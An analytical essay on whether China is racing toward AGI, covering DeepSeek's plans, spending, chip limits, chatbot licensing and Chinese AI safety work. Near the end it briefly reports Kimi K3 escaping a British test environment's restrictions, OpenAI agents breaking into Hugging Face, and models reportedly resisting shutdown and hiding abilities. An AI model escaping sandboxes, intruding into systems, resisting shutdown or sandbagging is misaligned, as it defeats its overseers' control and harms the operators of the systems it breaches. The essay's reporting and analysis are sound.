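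These scholars' access does not prove that they influence policy. Qi says that unofficial dialogues of this kind have had "tangible policy impact", but he gives no example. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI but governments make the decisions.

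The state also shapes what scholars write. Bequelin describes strict controls on academia and expression, and public grants steer research towards official priorities. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) predict that American military AI will push other countries to change their own forces. The Ministry of Education funded the paper through a grant for research on modernising China's "national security system and capabilities", a phrase from Party documents.

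Ideas can pass from Chinese leaders to scholars and from scholars to leaders. *Chinese Scholarly Perspectives*, a study of Chinese writing about American strategy in the Indo-Pacific, points out that official slogans signal which ideas leaders would like scholars to develop. Yan was ahead of policy when he argued in 2011–2013 that China should abandon its refusal to form alliances, about a decade before Xi declared a "no limits" partnership with Russia. Yan may not have persuaded anyone, however, since years of American pressure had given Xi his own reasons to move closer to Russia.

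Lu and Cai are a clearer case of scholars following the official line. They submitted their article in July 2025, but its conclusion praises the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi did not announce until September, so they must have added the praise later. A scholar with no interest in the initiative might well have added it too.

Chinese scholars reveal more about their views when they depart from the official line. In her 2026 article in the American magazine Foreign Policy, Xiao complained that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new government talks on AI and had left Americans to shape it. Chinese officials say that China does not want an AI arms race, yet Qi writes that both countries are seeking a military advantage. He had little to gain by saying this about his own government, so his remark is better evidence of how Chinese specialists see the rivalry than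 another denunciation of American hegemony would be.

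## Whether Chinese companies and the state are pursuing AGI

A few Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI, and the best evidence concerns DeepSeek. In May 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked to prospective investors for almost four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript is genuine. Huxiu, which published a long version, warned that software had produced the transcript and may have got names and numbers wrong. But 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, checked it with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek, which said the contents were authentic. A month before the leak, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang repeatedly stressed AGI to investors.

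### What Liang told investors

Liang said that DeepSeek works only on what leads to AGI and that its consumer and business products are by-products. He described the route as a staircase, on which the step for 2025 was getting models to reason at length before answering and the step for 2026 was agents. The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience, as an employee does. He expects such a model to do everything people can do, including develop its own successor, and he called that point a singularity. His plan is therefore one for recursive self-improvement. The last step is robots. In a separate collection of his remarks, he says that DeepSeek builds its models first for its own developers because that is the fastest way to AGI.

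Founders raising money have reasons to exaggerate, but Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek was a long way from fully commercializing, and that talking to him about product lines at any time in the previous three years would have been a waste of time. He then put in 20 billion yuan of the round's just over 50 billion himself, according to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. A founder who only wanted a high valuation would probably have promised earlier profits and risked less of his own money.

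Liang blamed DeepSeek's limits on a lack of compute. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and is 12 to 18 months behind the United States. That lag is longer than the three to six months DeepSeek estimated when it published V4, perhaps because Liang was comparing unreleased work or research capacity. He thought the world's largest models used about 800 billion parameters per token, while the largest Chinese ones used tens of billions. The 800 billion figure is his guess, because American companies don't publish this number.

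If he is right, the usual approximation shows how far out of reach such a model is. Training it on as many tokens as DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take

6 × 800 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

Training the larger model would take about sixteen times as much computation as training V4-Pro did. If 20,000 chips ran as fast as the ones that trained V3, they could repeat V4-Pro's main training run in about two weeks. The larger model would occupy all of them for about eight months, leaving none for research. Liang said DeepSeek chooses the size of its models based on what its resources allow.

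### Other companies' aims

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was AGI, which he expected to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He argued that because wages make up about half of world GDP, AGI would create the largest industry in the world (quoted in ChinaTalk). By September he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the real goal. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it profits if customers believe him, but his argument would appeal just as much to a businessman whose country had no rivals.

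Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants a model that trains itself through use. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes a system that acts in the world, learns from the results and modifies itself. He said this shortly before Zhipu went public, which is a reason for some caution. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next, where Yang and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

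Other executives are less interested. Baidu's Robin Li said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI, and Huawei's Ren Zhengfei has argued that China should use AI to solve practical problems. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, believes the Chinese AI community thinks less about AGI timelines and self-improvement than the American one does, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. AI that could do most human work would also meet most American definitions of AGI.

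Companies' actions can also differ from their announcements. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither described this as recursive self-improvement. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, cites both cases in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* to argue that foreigners who search Chinese speeches for the word "AGI" will miss some important work. Automating software development is profitable whatever a company believes about AGI, so this work would continue even if every Chinese founder stopped talking about AGI.

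### AGI through robots

Qian's main finding is that many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come through contact with the physical world. The common view in Silicon Valley is that recursive self-improvement will happen in software, inside data centres. These Chinese researchers expect developers to first build a model that handles images and sound as well as language, then add a "world model", which predicts how an action will change its surroundings. A robot then carries out the action, and the difference between the prediction and the result becomes new training data. Qian calls this an embodied closed loop. It runs much more slowly than a software loop because a robot has to physically perform each action, such as picking up a cup, to produce a result.

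Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AI to learn first from conversations with people, then by acting as an agent in virtual worlds, and finally by acting in the physical world. Wu thinks a self-improving system will run out of things to learn if it has only text, because text contains only what people have already expressed.

Researchers may favour this theory partly because it suits China, which is short of chips but good at making robots. Qian thinks the chip shortage and sincere belief in the theory developed together. American export controls probably increased support for the theory, but they cannot have created the belief. Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI in the 1980s, and according to Hannas and colleagues, Beijing scientists proposed reaching AGI this way in 2021, a year before the main chip controls.

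DeepSeek, the Chinese company most committed to AGI, does not fit this pattern, and its plan is much closer to the American one. Liang puts robots after self-improvement, and said that world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. He called the ability to handle images and sound a mere component, although Graylin heard in Shanghai two months later that DeepSeek regards it as a prerequisite for AGI. Qian herself reports that Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are all putting more effort into coding agents.

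The difference affects how dangerous a race would be. If AGI requires years of physical experience, no country can suddenly pull far ahead by automating its research, so countries have less reason to panic about a rival's lead. Chinese officials who believe this could stay fairly calm even if the United States rushed to build AGI. They might change their minds quickly if software alone turned out to be enough.

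### Comparing the spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced about $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. This is usually compared with Alibaba's pledge of 380 billion yuan, although that pledge covers only one company and is spread over three years.

| | Total | Per company per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four American companies, 2026 | $650 billion | $163 billion |
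| Alibaba, three-year pledge from early 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) | $17.5 billion |
| DeepSeek, money raised in 2026 | About 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) | Not all for use in 2026 |

On this basis the average American company is spending about nine times as much as Alibaba planned to. The gap has grown since 2024, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google invested an average of $69 billion each, about four times Alibaba's planned rate. If three more Chinese companies matched Alibaba, the four together would spend $70 billion a year, or 11% of the American total. That estimate may be too low for late 2026, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered $35 billion of RTX Pro 5500s.

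DeepSeek's figure combines its first funding round with a second in the autumn. Earlier reports put the second round at about 105.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. DeepSeek raised more in 2026 than Alibaba had planned to invest in an average year.

None of these totals measures spending on AGI. The American companies and Alibaba also use their data centres to run ordinary cloud services. A count of money invested in equipment leaves out the rent that Chinese laboratories pay for Nvidia chips abroad. Some costs, such as construction, are lower in China, but the price of Nvidia's chips is not.

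### Weak belief or too few chips

Low spending could mean that Chinese companies don't believe in AGI or that they can't get the chips. Suppose a company wants computing power worth D but can obtain only C. It will spend whichever is smaller:

spending = min(D, C)

If companies can each buy at most $20 billion of chips, one that wants $30 billion of chips and one that wants $150 billion will both spend $20 billion. Their spending is evidence of how badly they want AGI only if they could have bought more and chose not to.

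DeepSeek's chip shortage looks real. Liang said that training a model as large as the biggest foreign ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and that DeepSeek couldn't do it even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. That is about $148,000 per processor, which might well cover the hardware if Nvidia could sell it to China. Chinese companies also ordered more than ten times as many H200s for 2026 as Beijing was reportedly prepared to allow. They wanted many of those chips to serve customers, however, so they are short of compute but don't necessarily believe in AGI.

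The sceptic in ChinaTalk's 2025 debate had a better argument in how China distributes its chips than in the size of the budgets. China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they ended up in small clusters all over the country, many of them underused. A shortage can explain why China has fewer chips than America, but not why it spreads them so thinly. Liang's 20,000 chips would be about 2% of one million, although his are probably more powerful than most. He similarly complained that China has too many companies training large models, and said that two big ones and two small ones would be enough.

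Companies have no reason to give their chips to a competitor, but a government that had made AGI its main goal could have pushed them to pool their resources or supplied the country's best laboratory itself. The spread of chips across companies is therefore much stronger evidence that AGI is not the state's main goal than that it is not DeepSeek's.

### The dispute over a state programme

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and argue that China's strategy puts long-term development first. Brookings agrees that Chinese developers are mostly competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

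Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argues that the emphasis on adoption in AI Plus is no evidence against an AGI programme, because Beijing treats wide adoption and frontier research as two parts of one strategy. His argument is reasonable, since a country could earn money and public support from ordinary AI while using the same models and data centres to work towards AGI.

His best example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city set up in 2020 with support from two national ministries. Its task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which almost certainly doesn't mean office software, so the Chinese state does fund AGI research. Hannas and colleagues count the institute as part of one of two large state-funded groups working on AGI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the other.

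Johnson's evidence for a national drive is weaker. He cites a competition in Anhui province with more than 300 teams and another in Inner Mongolia with over 120 companies. Both were for applications of *tongyong* AI, an ambiguous term, and nobody could have entered an application of AGI in 2023. He also treats an industry ministry meeting of June 2025 as proof that AGI had entered industrial policy, but the passage he quotes is about "general large models". The 2026 Five-Year Plan lists such models separately from *tongyong* AI. As Qian notes, this makes it more likely that the planners meant AGI by *tongyong* AI in 2026. For the same reason, it is a mistake to read every earlier mention of general models as meaning AGI.

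The known budgets and clusters also fit a research programme better than a sprint.

| Measure | What is known | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Early state AI "megaproject" | About $300 million, divided among dozens of small projects | Broad research funding |
| National AI fund's stake in DeepSeek, July 2026 | About 0.28%, for 1 billion yuan | Support without control |
| All computing centres in Wuhan | 30 exaflops projected for 2025 | At most about a quarter of the processing power Liang wanted for one model |

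*DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that the national AI fund invested in DeepSeek. Graylin was right to call DeepSeek partly state-owned that summer, but the state's stake was very small. The latest round of the state's chip fund raised 344 times as much as the national AI fund put into DeepSeek. A government can want chips for many reasons besides AGI, so the chip fund, Beijing's largest investment, doesn't show which kind of AI Beijing expects to need them for.

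A secret programme might not appear in these figures, but it would need tens of thousands of the advanced chips that Chinese companies are struggling to obtain.

### How the assessment changed by late 2026

In early 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, but said this might change if the government or major investors pooled resources and talked differently about AGI. The investors have since gone some way towards this. At the time, ChinaTalk valued DeepSeek at $10 billion at most and noted that no other large Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion. By November 2026, DeepSeek was worth about $92 billion, and Tencent, a competitor, was among the largest investors in both of its funding rounds.

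The government has done less to pursue AGI. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to the world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. A year later the Five-Year Plan promised to explore paths to AGI, but did not include this in its summary of priorities. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's second round. One was China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company with large computing centres. It invested roughly 8 billion yuan, about 7.7% of the round, for about 1.3% of DeepSeek. This may be a commercial investment like Tencent's. If China Mobile started reserving its computing centres for DeepSeek, the case for a state programme would be much stronger.

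Most of the new evidence Thompson reported in September 2026 was about companies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told him that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. Matt Sheehan told him that AI is now the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that they don't judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer.

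### Rhetoric, results or conviction

Dates help to show where the Chinese interest came from.

| Date | Chinese development | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Beijing's AGI institute opens | OpenAI releases GPT-3 in June |
| May 2021 | Wuhan announces a "general AI" platform | No comparable American talk of an AGI race |
| April and May 2023 | The Politburo and the Beijing city government promote *tongyong* AI | ChatGPT; American chip controls |
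| Early 2025 | Alibaba names AGI as its goal | DeepSeek's R1; the American Stargate data-centre project |
| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan promises to explore paths to AGI | Washington's "Winning the Race" plan; rapid progress in both countries |

American rhetoric came too late to explain the first three rows of the table. Aschenbrenner published his call for a decisive lead in June 2024, and the White House released its plan a year later. The founders of the Beijing institute seem to have acted mainly on conviction, since their approach differed from OpenAI's and three months would have been very little time to plan an institute in response to GPT-3. The Politburo's interest in 2023 looks like a response to ChatGPT.

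In 2025 a Chinese result also mattered. The investor Allen Zhu had called believers in AGI "delusional" a year earlier, but in February he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. DeepSeek was following OpenAI's reasoning model, so an American achievement still contributed to his change of mind. Alibaba's pledge is harder to attribute, because it came about a month after both R1 and Stargate. Rhetoric could also have influenced the change in the Five-Year Plan, but by then the planners had many new capabilities to react to.

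The companies would therefore probably stay interested in AGI even if Washington changed its language. An American slowdown would affect them more because, as Chorzempa says, they see themselves as fast followers. Lifting the chip controls would probably speed them up. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek had never come close to the point where making models larger stops improving them, and that only a lack of compute had kept it from trying to get there.

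## Content controls and the speed of Chinese AI

Baidu demonstrated ERNIE Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, in March 2023 but could not open it to the public for more than five months. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate takes delays like this as evidence that China is not racing to AGI, arguing that a government in a hurry would not hold up its own companies' products for political review.

The inference holds only if the delays slow the kind of AI the government is supposedly racing to build. Chinese regulators delay public chatbots but barely restrict the training of frontier models, so the delays are better evidence of Beijing's commercial priorities than of its interest in AGI.

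### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. According to AGORA's English text, they cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

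A company has to assess the security of its service and file it with the regulator if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people qualifies. Under a guide from Guangzhou's city government, the company applies to its local internet regulator, and the provincial office passes the application to Beijing. The national regulator then publishes a filing number. An app that merely connects to an already filed model needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

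China Media Project notes that in practice a company must file with the government before launching a chatbot, though the interim measures don't specify whether it must. China's older system for recommendation algorithms gives companies ten working days after launch to file. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) calls the chatbot requirement a licence and says China was the first country to require one for such services.

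A national technical standard, in force since November 2025, sets out how companies should test their models. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content their service offers, and have to update it at least monthly. They also have to filter their training data. China Media Project found sample questions, produced partly by an organisation that helped draft the standard, in which advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power.

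To pass under an earlier version of the standard, from February 2024, a model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden subjects and no more than 5% of those on a list of acceptable ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all.

Companies also have to label the images and video their models generate. Since September 2025 they have had to add a hidden label to each file as well as a visible one. Labeling is a small burden compared with the review before launch.

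### ERNIE Bot and the length of the queue

Baidu showed ERNIE Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later. The interim measures were not in force for the first 152 of those days. Baidu was mostly waiting for the government to write the rules, so its delay is a poor guide to how long later chatbots have waited. ChinaTalk reports only that the process takes "several months" for some companies.

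Baidu might not have launched immediately even without the rules. Google, which didn't need a licence, announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and dropped the waiting list in most countries 93 days later, on 10 May. If Baidu would have taken as long without the rules, regulation delayed its launch by about 75 days.

The delay also hurt Baidu less than it would have hurt an American company. Baidu's Chinese competitors had to wait too, and Zhang notes that by February officials had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT to their users. Baidu also kept improving its technology, and in June it announced a better model, ERNIE 3.5, while the public was still waiting for the chatbot.

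The regulator has since cleared services much faster. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the regulator's totals for 2023 and 2024, and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives those for 2025. The latest figure comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

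| Year | New services filed | Total at end of period | New filings per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from August) | 64 | 64 | |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 20 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 37 |
| 2026 (to 31 October) | 497 | 1,245 | 50 |

These figures don't show whether the wait has become shorter. In a steady queue, the number of services waiting equals the number cleared each month multiplied by the months each one waits. If 50 are cleared each month, the wait could be one month with 50 services in the queue, or six months with 300. The table also leaves out companies that failed or gave up.

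Foreign companies may wait longest. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024. Apple completed the Chinese filing for tablets and laptops only in November 2026, according to a headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Apple also faced commercial and political obstacles in China, and its delay gave Chinese phone makers more time to catch up.

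### What the regulator dropped from its draft

The regulator published a much stricter draft in April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

| Subject | April draft | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Arguably covered | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
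| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that could sway or mobilise the public |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Forbidden answers | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the problem, with no deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No fines of its own |
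| Politics | Output must reflect core socialist values | Services must uphold core socialist values |

It is unclear whether the draft covered research, since the Chinese sentence can mean either all development of generative AI or only development for public services, but the final text is unambiguous on this point.

Officials dropped demands that no language model could have met, such as producing only true statements, but kept the political demands. Zhang thinks the text was a compromise after hard negotiations between the internet regulator and other agencies, and that those who favoured developing AI gained more from it.

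The exemption for research and internal use makes censorship much weaker evidence that China lacks interest in AGI. A Chinese laboratory can train as large a model as its chips allow and use it to write code or run experiments without filing anything. Recursive self-improvement would take place inside a laboratory, so the 2023 measures would not slow it until the company wanted to offer the result to the public. Companies that serve the public have to follow some rules on the source and quality of their training data, but those rules do not limit computing power.

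### The cost of censorship

DeepSeek's paper on R1 contains one of the few useful measurements of how much refusals lower a model's performance. On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 63.7%, below the 68% of the older V3. DeepSeek blamed safety training, which had taught R1 to refuse some questions, and said R1 would otherwise have scored over 70%, at least six percentage points higher. Such training also covers subjects like violence and crime, so political censorship explains only part of the loss. R1 still performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, so the refusals do not appear to have damaged its reasoning.

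In English, China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen named some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. All three companies had to follow the same rules, so the differences suggest they have some choice in how strictly to apply them.

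The loss of training data is harder to measure, because companies seldom publish how much text they discard for political reasons. Filtering out articles about Tibet or Tiananmen would certainly make a model worse at history, but it would probably make little difference to coding and mathematics, which matter far more for automating AI research.

### Lenient when growth matters

Zhang argues that China's AI rules do more to encourage the industry than to restrain it. Chinese officials and courts have a lot of discretion in enforcing rules, so they look to a new regulation for signs of what the leadership wants. Investors do the same. They were nervous in 2023 because a crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value. They took the softened measures as evidence that the government wanted AI to grow.

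Zhang points out that the state also has money at stake because it invests in AI companies and buys from them. In an earlier article, Zhang (2023) expected regulation to help Chinese AI companies in the short term but warned that protecting large firms from accountability could eventually stifle innovation.

Local governments' behaviour supports her argument. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total, as an achievement. The city therefore has little reason to obstruct filings.

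This leniency may be temporary. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises Zhang's view that Chinese officials typically leave an industry alone, suddenly crack down and then relax again. Alibaba and Tencent went through this cycle. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise describes minimal regulation of AI from 2017 to early 2020.

### Stricter rules in 2026

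China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its AI article commits the state to supporting algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure and to improving risk monitoring, so it is partly industrial policy. The amendments also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan.

The rules on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, took effect on 15 July and are much harder to call lenient. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Love, Simulated* that companies may not offer virtual partners to minors or encourage any user to become emotionally dependent. They must also show a reminder to people who have used a companion for two hours without a break, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user is at risk of suicide.

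Alibaba ended its companion service on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent had closed its own two weeks earlier. ByteDance gave users of its Doubao app, about 345 million a month, until October to move their data to a sister app. The market was worth an estimated 50 billion yuan in 2025, and forecasters expected it to exceed 120 billion by 2027. The largest fine under the rules is 200,000 yuan, less than $30,000, so the companies were probably more worried about losing the regulator's goodwill than about the fine.

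Some observers connect the rules to China's falling birth rate, because people with virtual partners may be less likely to look for real ones. Whether or not that was the motive, Beijing was willing to disrupt a fast-growing AI business for social reasons unrelated to the United States.

Enforcement has also become more visible. By July the regulator had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Only about 2,200 services had filed or registered by the end of October, so many products had probably been operating outside the system. The same digest reports that Wuhan was drafting measures to support AI agents, so officials were promoting some new uses of AI while restricting others.

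China still has no general AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on one and to create safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, Caixin reported. The State Council first put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, so the law may still take some time. Wang also promised to expand AI Plus, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). In July the agency had linked the law to AI's effects on the economy and jobs, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. An agency responsible for growth is unlikely to want a law that slows the industry much. But standards for the whole life of a system could cover training, which the 2023 measures mostly do not regulate.

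### What the controls say about each race

In the industrial race, the controls show that Beijing will give up some speed and revenue to protect political control and, since 2026, to prevent some social harms. The losses have usually been modest. Companies have launched over a thousand services under the filing system, and Beijing softened the rules that would have burdened them most.

The controls are only weak evidence that China is not sprinting toward AGI, because a sprinting government would give up little by imposing them. If such a government would censor chatbots 85% of the time and one that was not sprinting would do so 95% of the time, seeing the censorship raises the chance that China is not sprinting from 50% to only about 53%. A limit on the size of training runs, or a review before a laboratory could use a new model internally, would be much stronger evidence. The controls are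 no evidence about a military race, since the 2023 measures cover only services for the public.

Zhang thinks American chip controls made China's AI rules looser, because a fiercer technological rivalry gave Beijing less reason to regulate strictly. She quotes a Chinese legal scholar who called the failure to develop AI the biggest threat to national security. The timing fits her account, since the softer text came nine months after the October 2022 controls.

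But China's weak economy could explain the change just as well. Youth unemployment passed 20% in June 2023, and that September the internet regulator proposed relaxing its rules on sending data abroad, a change that had nothing to do with chips. Chinese officials had also softened drafts before the chip controls. Zhang describes how they dropped most of the data protection provisions from an e-commerce law after technology companies lobbied against them. Officials were already moving toward leniency, and American pressure probably strengthened the case for it.

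The censorship has little to do with American policy. Zhang counts more than 30 sets of rules on online content since 2011. The regulator began requiring security assessments for new online news services in 2017, two years before the United States put leading Chinese AI companies on the Entity List. If the United States stopped seeking a lead, the Party would still censor chatbots, and officials who want stricter AI rules might get them slightly more easily.

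## Chinese AI safety research and support for restraint

China's rules on chatbots put almost no limits on which models laboratories can train. The most likely advocates of stricter limits are a small group of scientists and policy advisers who fear that humans could lose control of advanced AI. If they succeeded, China might hold back for its own reasons, even while the United States was seeking a lead.

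### What the scientists have proposed

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote in 2015 that machines could surpass the human brain. In 2021 he helped write one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. He also signed the 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it was too sharp. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that BAAI itself has produced little safety research.

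Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should grow at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. If capability got ahead, a laboratory could return to the line by improving safety faster or by slowing capability development, and Zhou mostly argues for improving safety faster. The two axes have no common unit, so a laboratory can't use the graph to decide when to stop.

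Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University thinks intelligence conflicts with control, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent. He wants rigorous evaluations, and supervision that covers research and development as well as use. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

Andrew Yao, also at Tsinghua, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In a 2024 paper in Science, he, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and suggested that it set up a working group. In January 2026 People's Daily printed a dialogue between Zeng and one of its commentators about superintelligence,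 so the subject is not taboo.

Some Americans suspect that such warnings are meant to fool foreigners. Logogram points out that Huang, Zhou and Zhang gave most of their warnings in Chinese, often to audiences in China, and that nobody promoted them abroad. The scientists are probably sincere. But only the pause, among these proposals, would have slowed AI development directly, and Huang has since moved away from it.

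### Research and company testing

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, is the main source of figures on Chinese AI safety research. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months and identified 11 groups that had written a large share of them.

Its tests of finished models are less encouraging. According to the summaries in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in early 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models could raise such indices even if their safeguards stayed the same.

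The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for safety tests (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). In late 2025, a state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

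Companies disclose much less. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in September 2026, which is at least a small delay.

### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that month, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain, and the new model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

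Removing the data also makes a model less useful to defenders, who need the same skills as attackers. The Straits Times reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff analysed the intrusion with Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 because more restricted American models had proved less useful. But removing the data suits open-weight models, because people who download one can often strip out its refusals but would have to teach it missing skills themselves.

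Moonshot had motives besides public safety. It had been embarrassed in August, when its Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. Beijing proposed an export ban on AI that writes malicious code only a week before the new release, too late to change the training data, but the company may have expected the proposal.

Moonshot's choice is good evidence that a Chinese company will give up some capability to prevent misuse, but weak evidence that one would train its models more slowly.

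### Institutions without much power

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, gave the safety scientists an official-looking platform. It is a coalition that includes Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, though its members describe it as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Its leading figures include Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and State Council adviser Xue Lan.

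CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Some of its members test models, but CnAISDA does not. It also has no power to stop a model's release. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) think the government backs CnAISDA mostly because China wants a part in global discussions, and that the group may have influenced a speech by Xi Jinping.

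The national AI safety framework shows more clearly how official concern has grown. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes it under the guidance of the internet regulator.

| Edition | What it added on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
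| 3.0, September 2026 | AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement; some models have reportedly resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities or broken into real systems |

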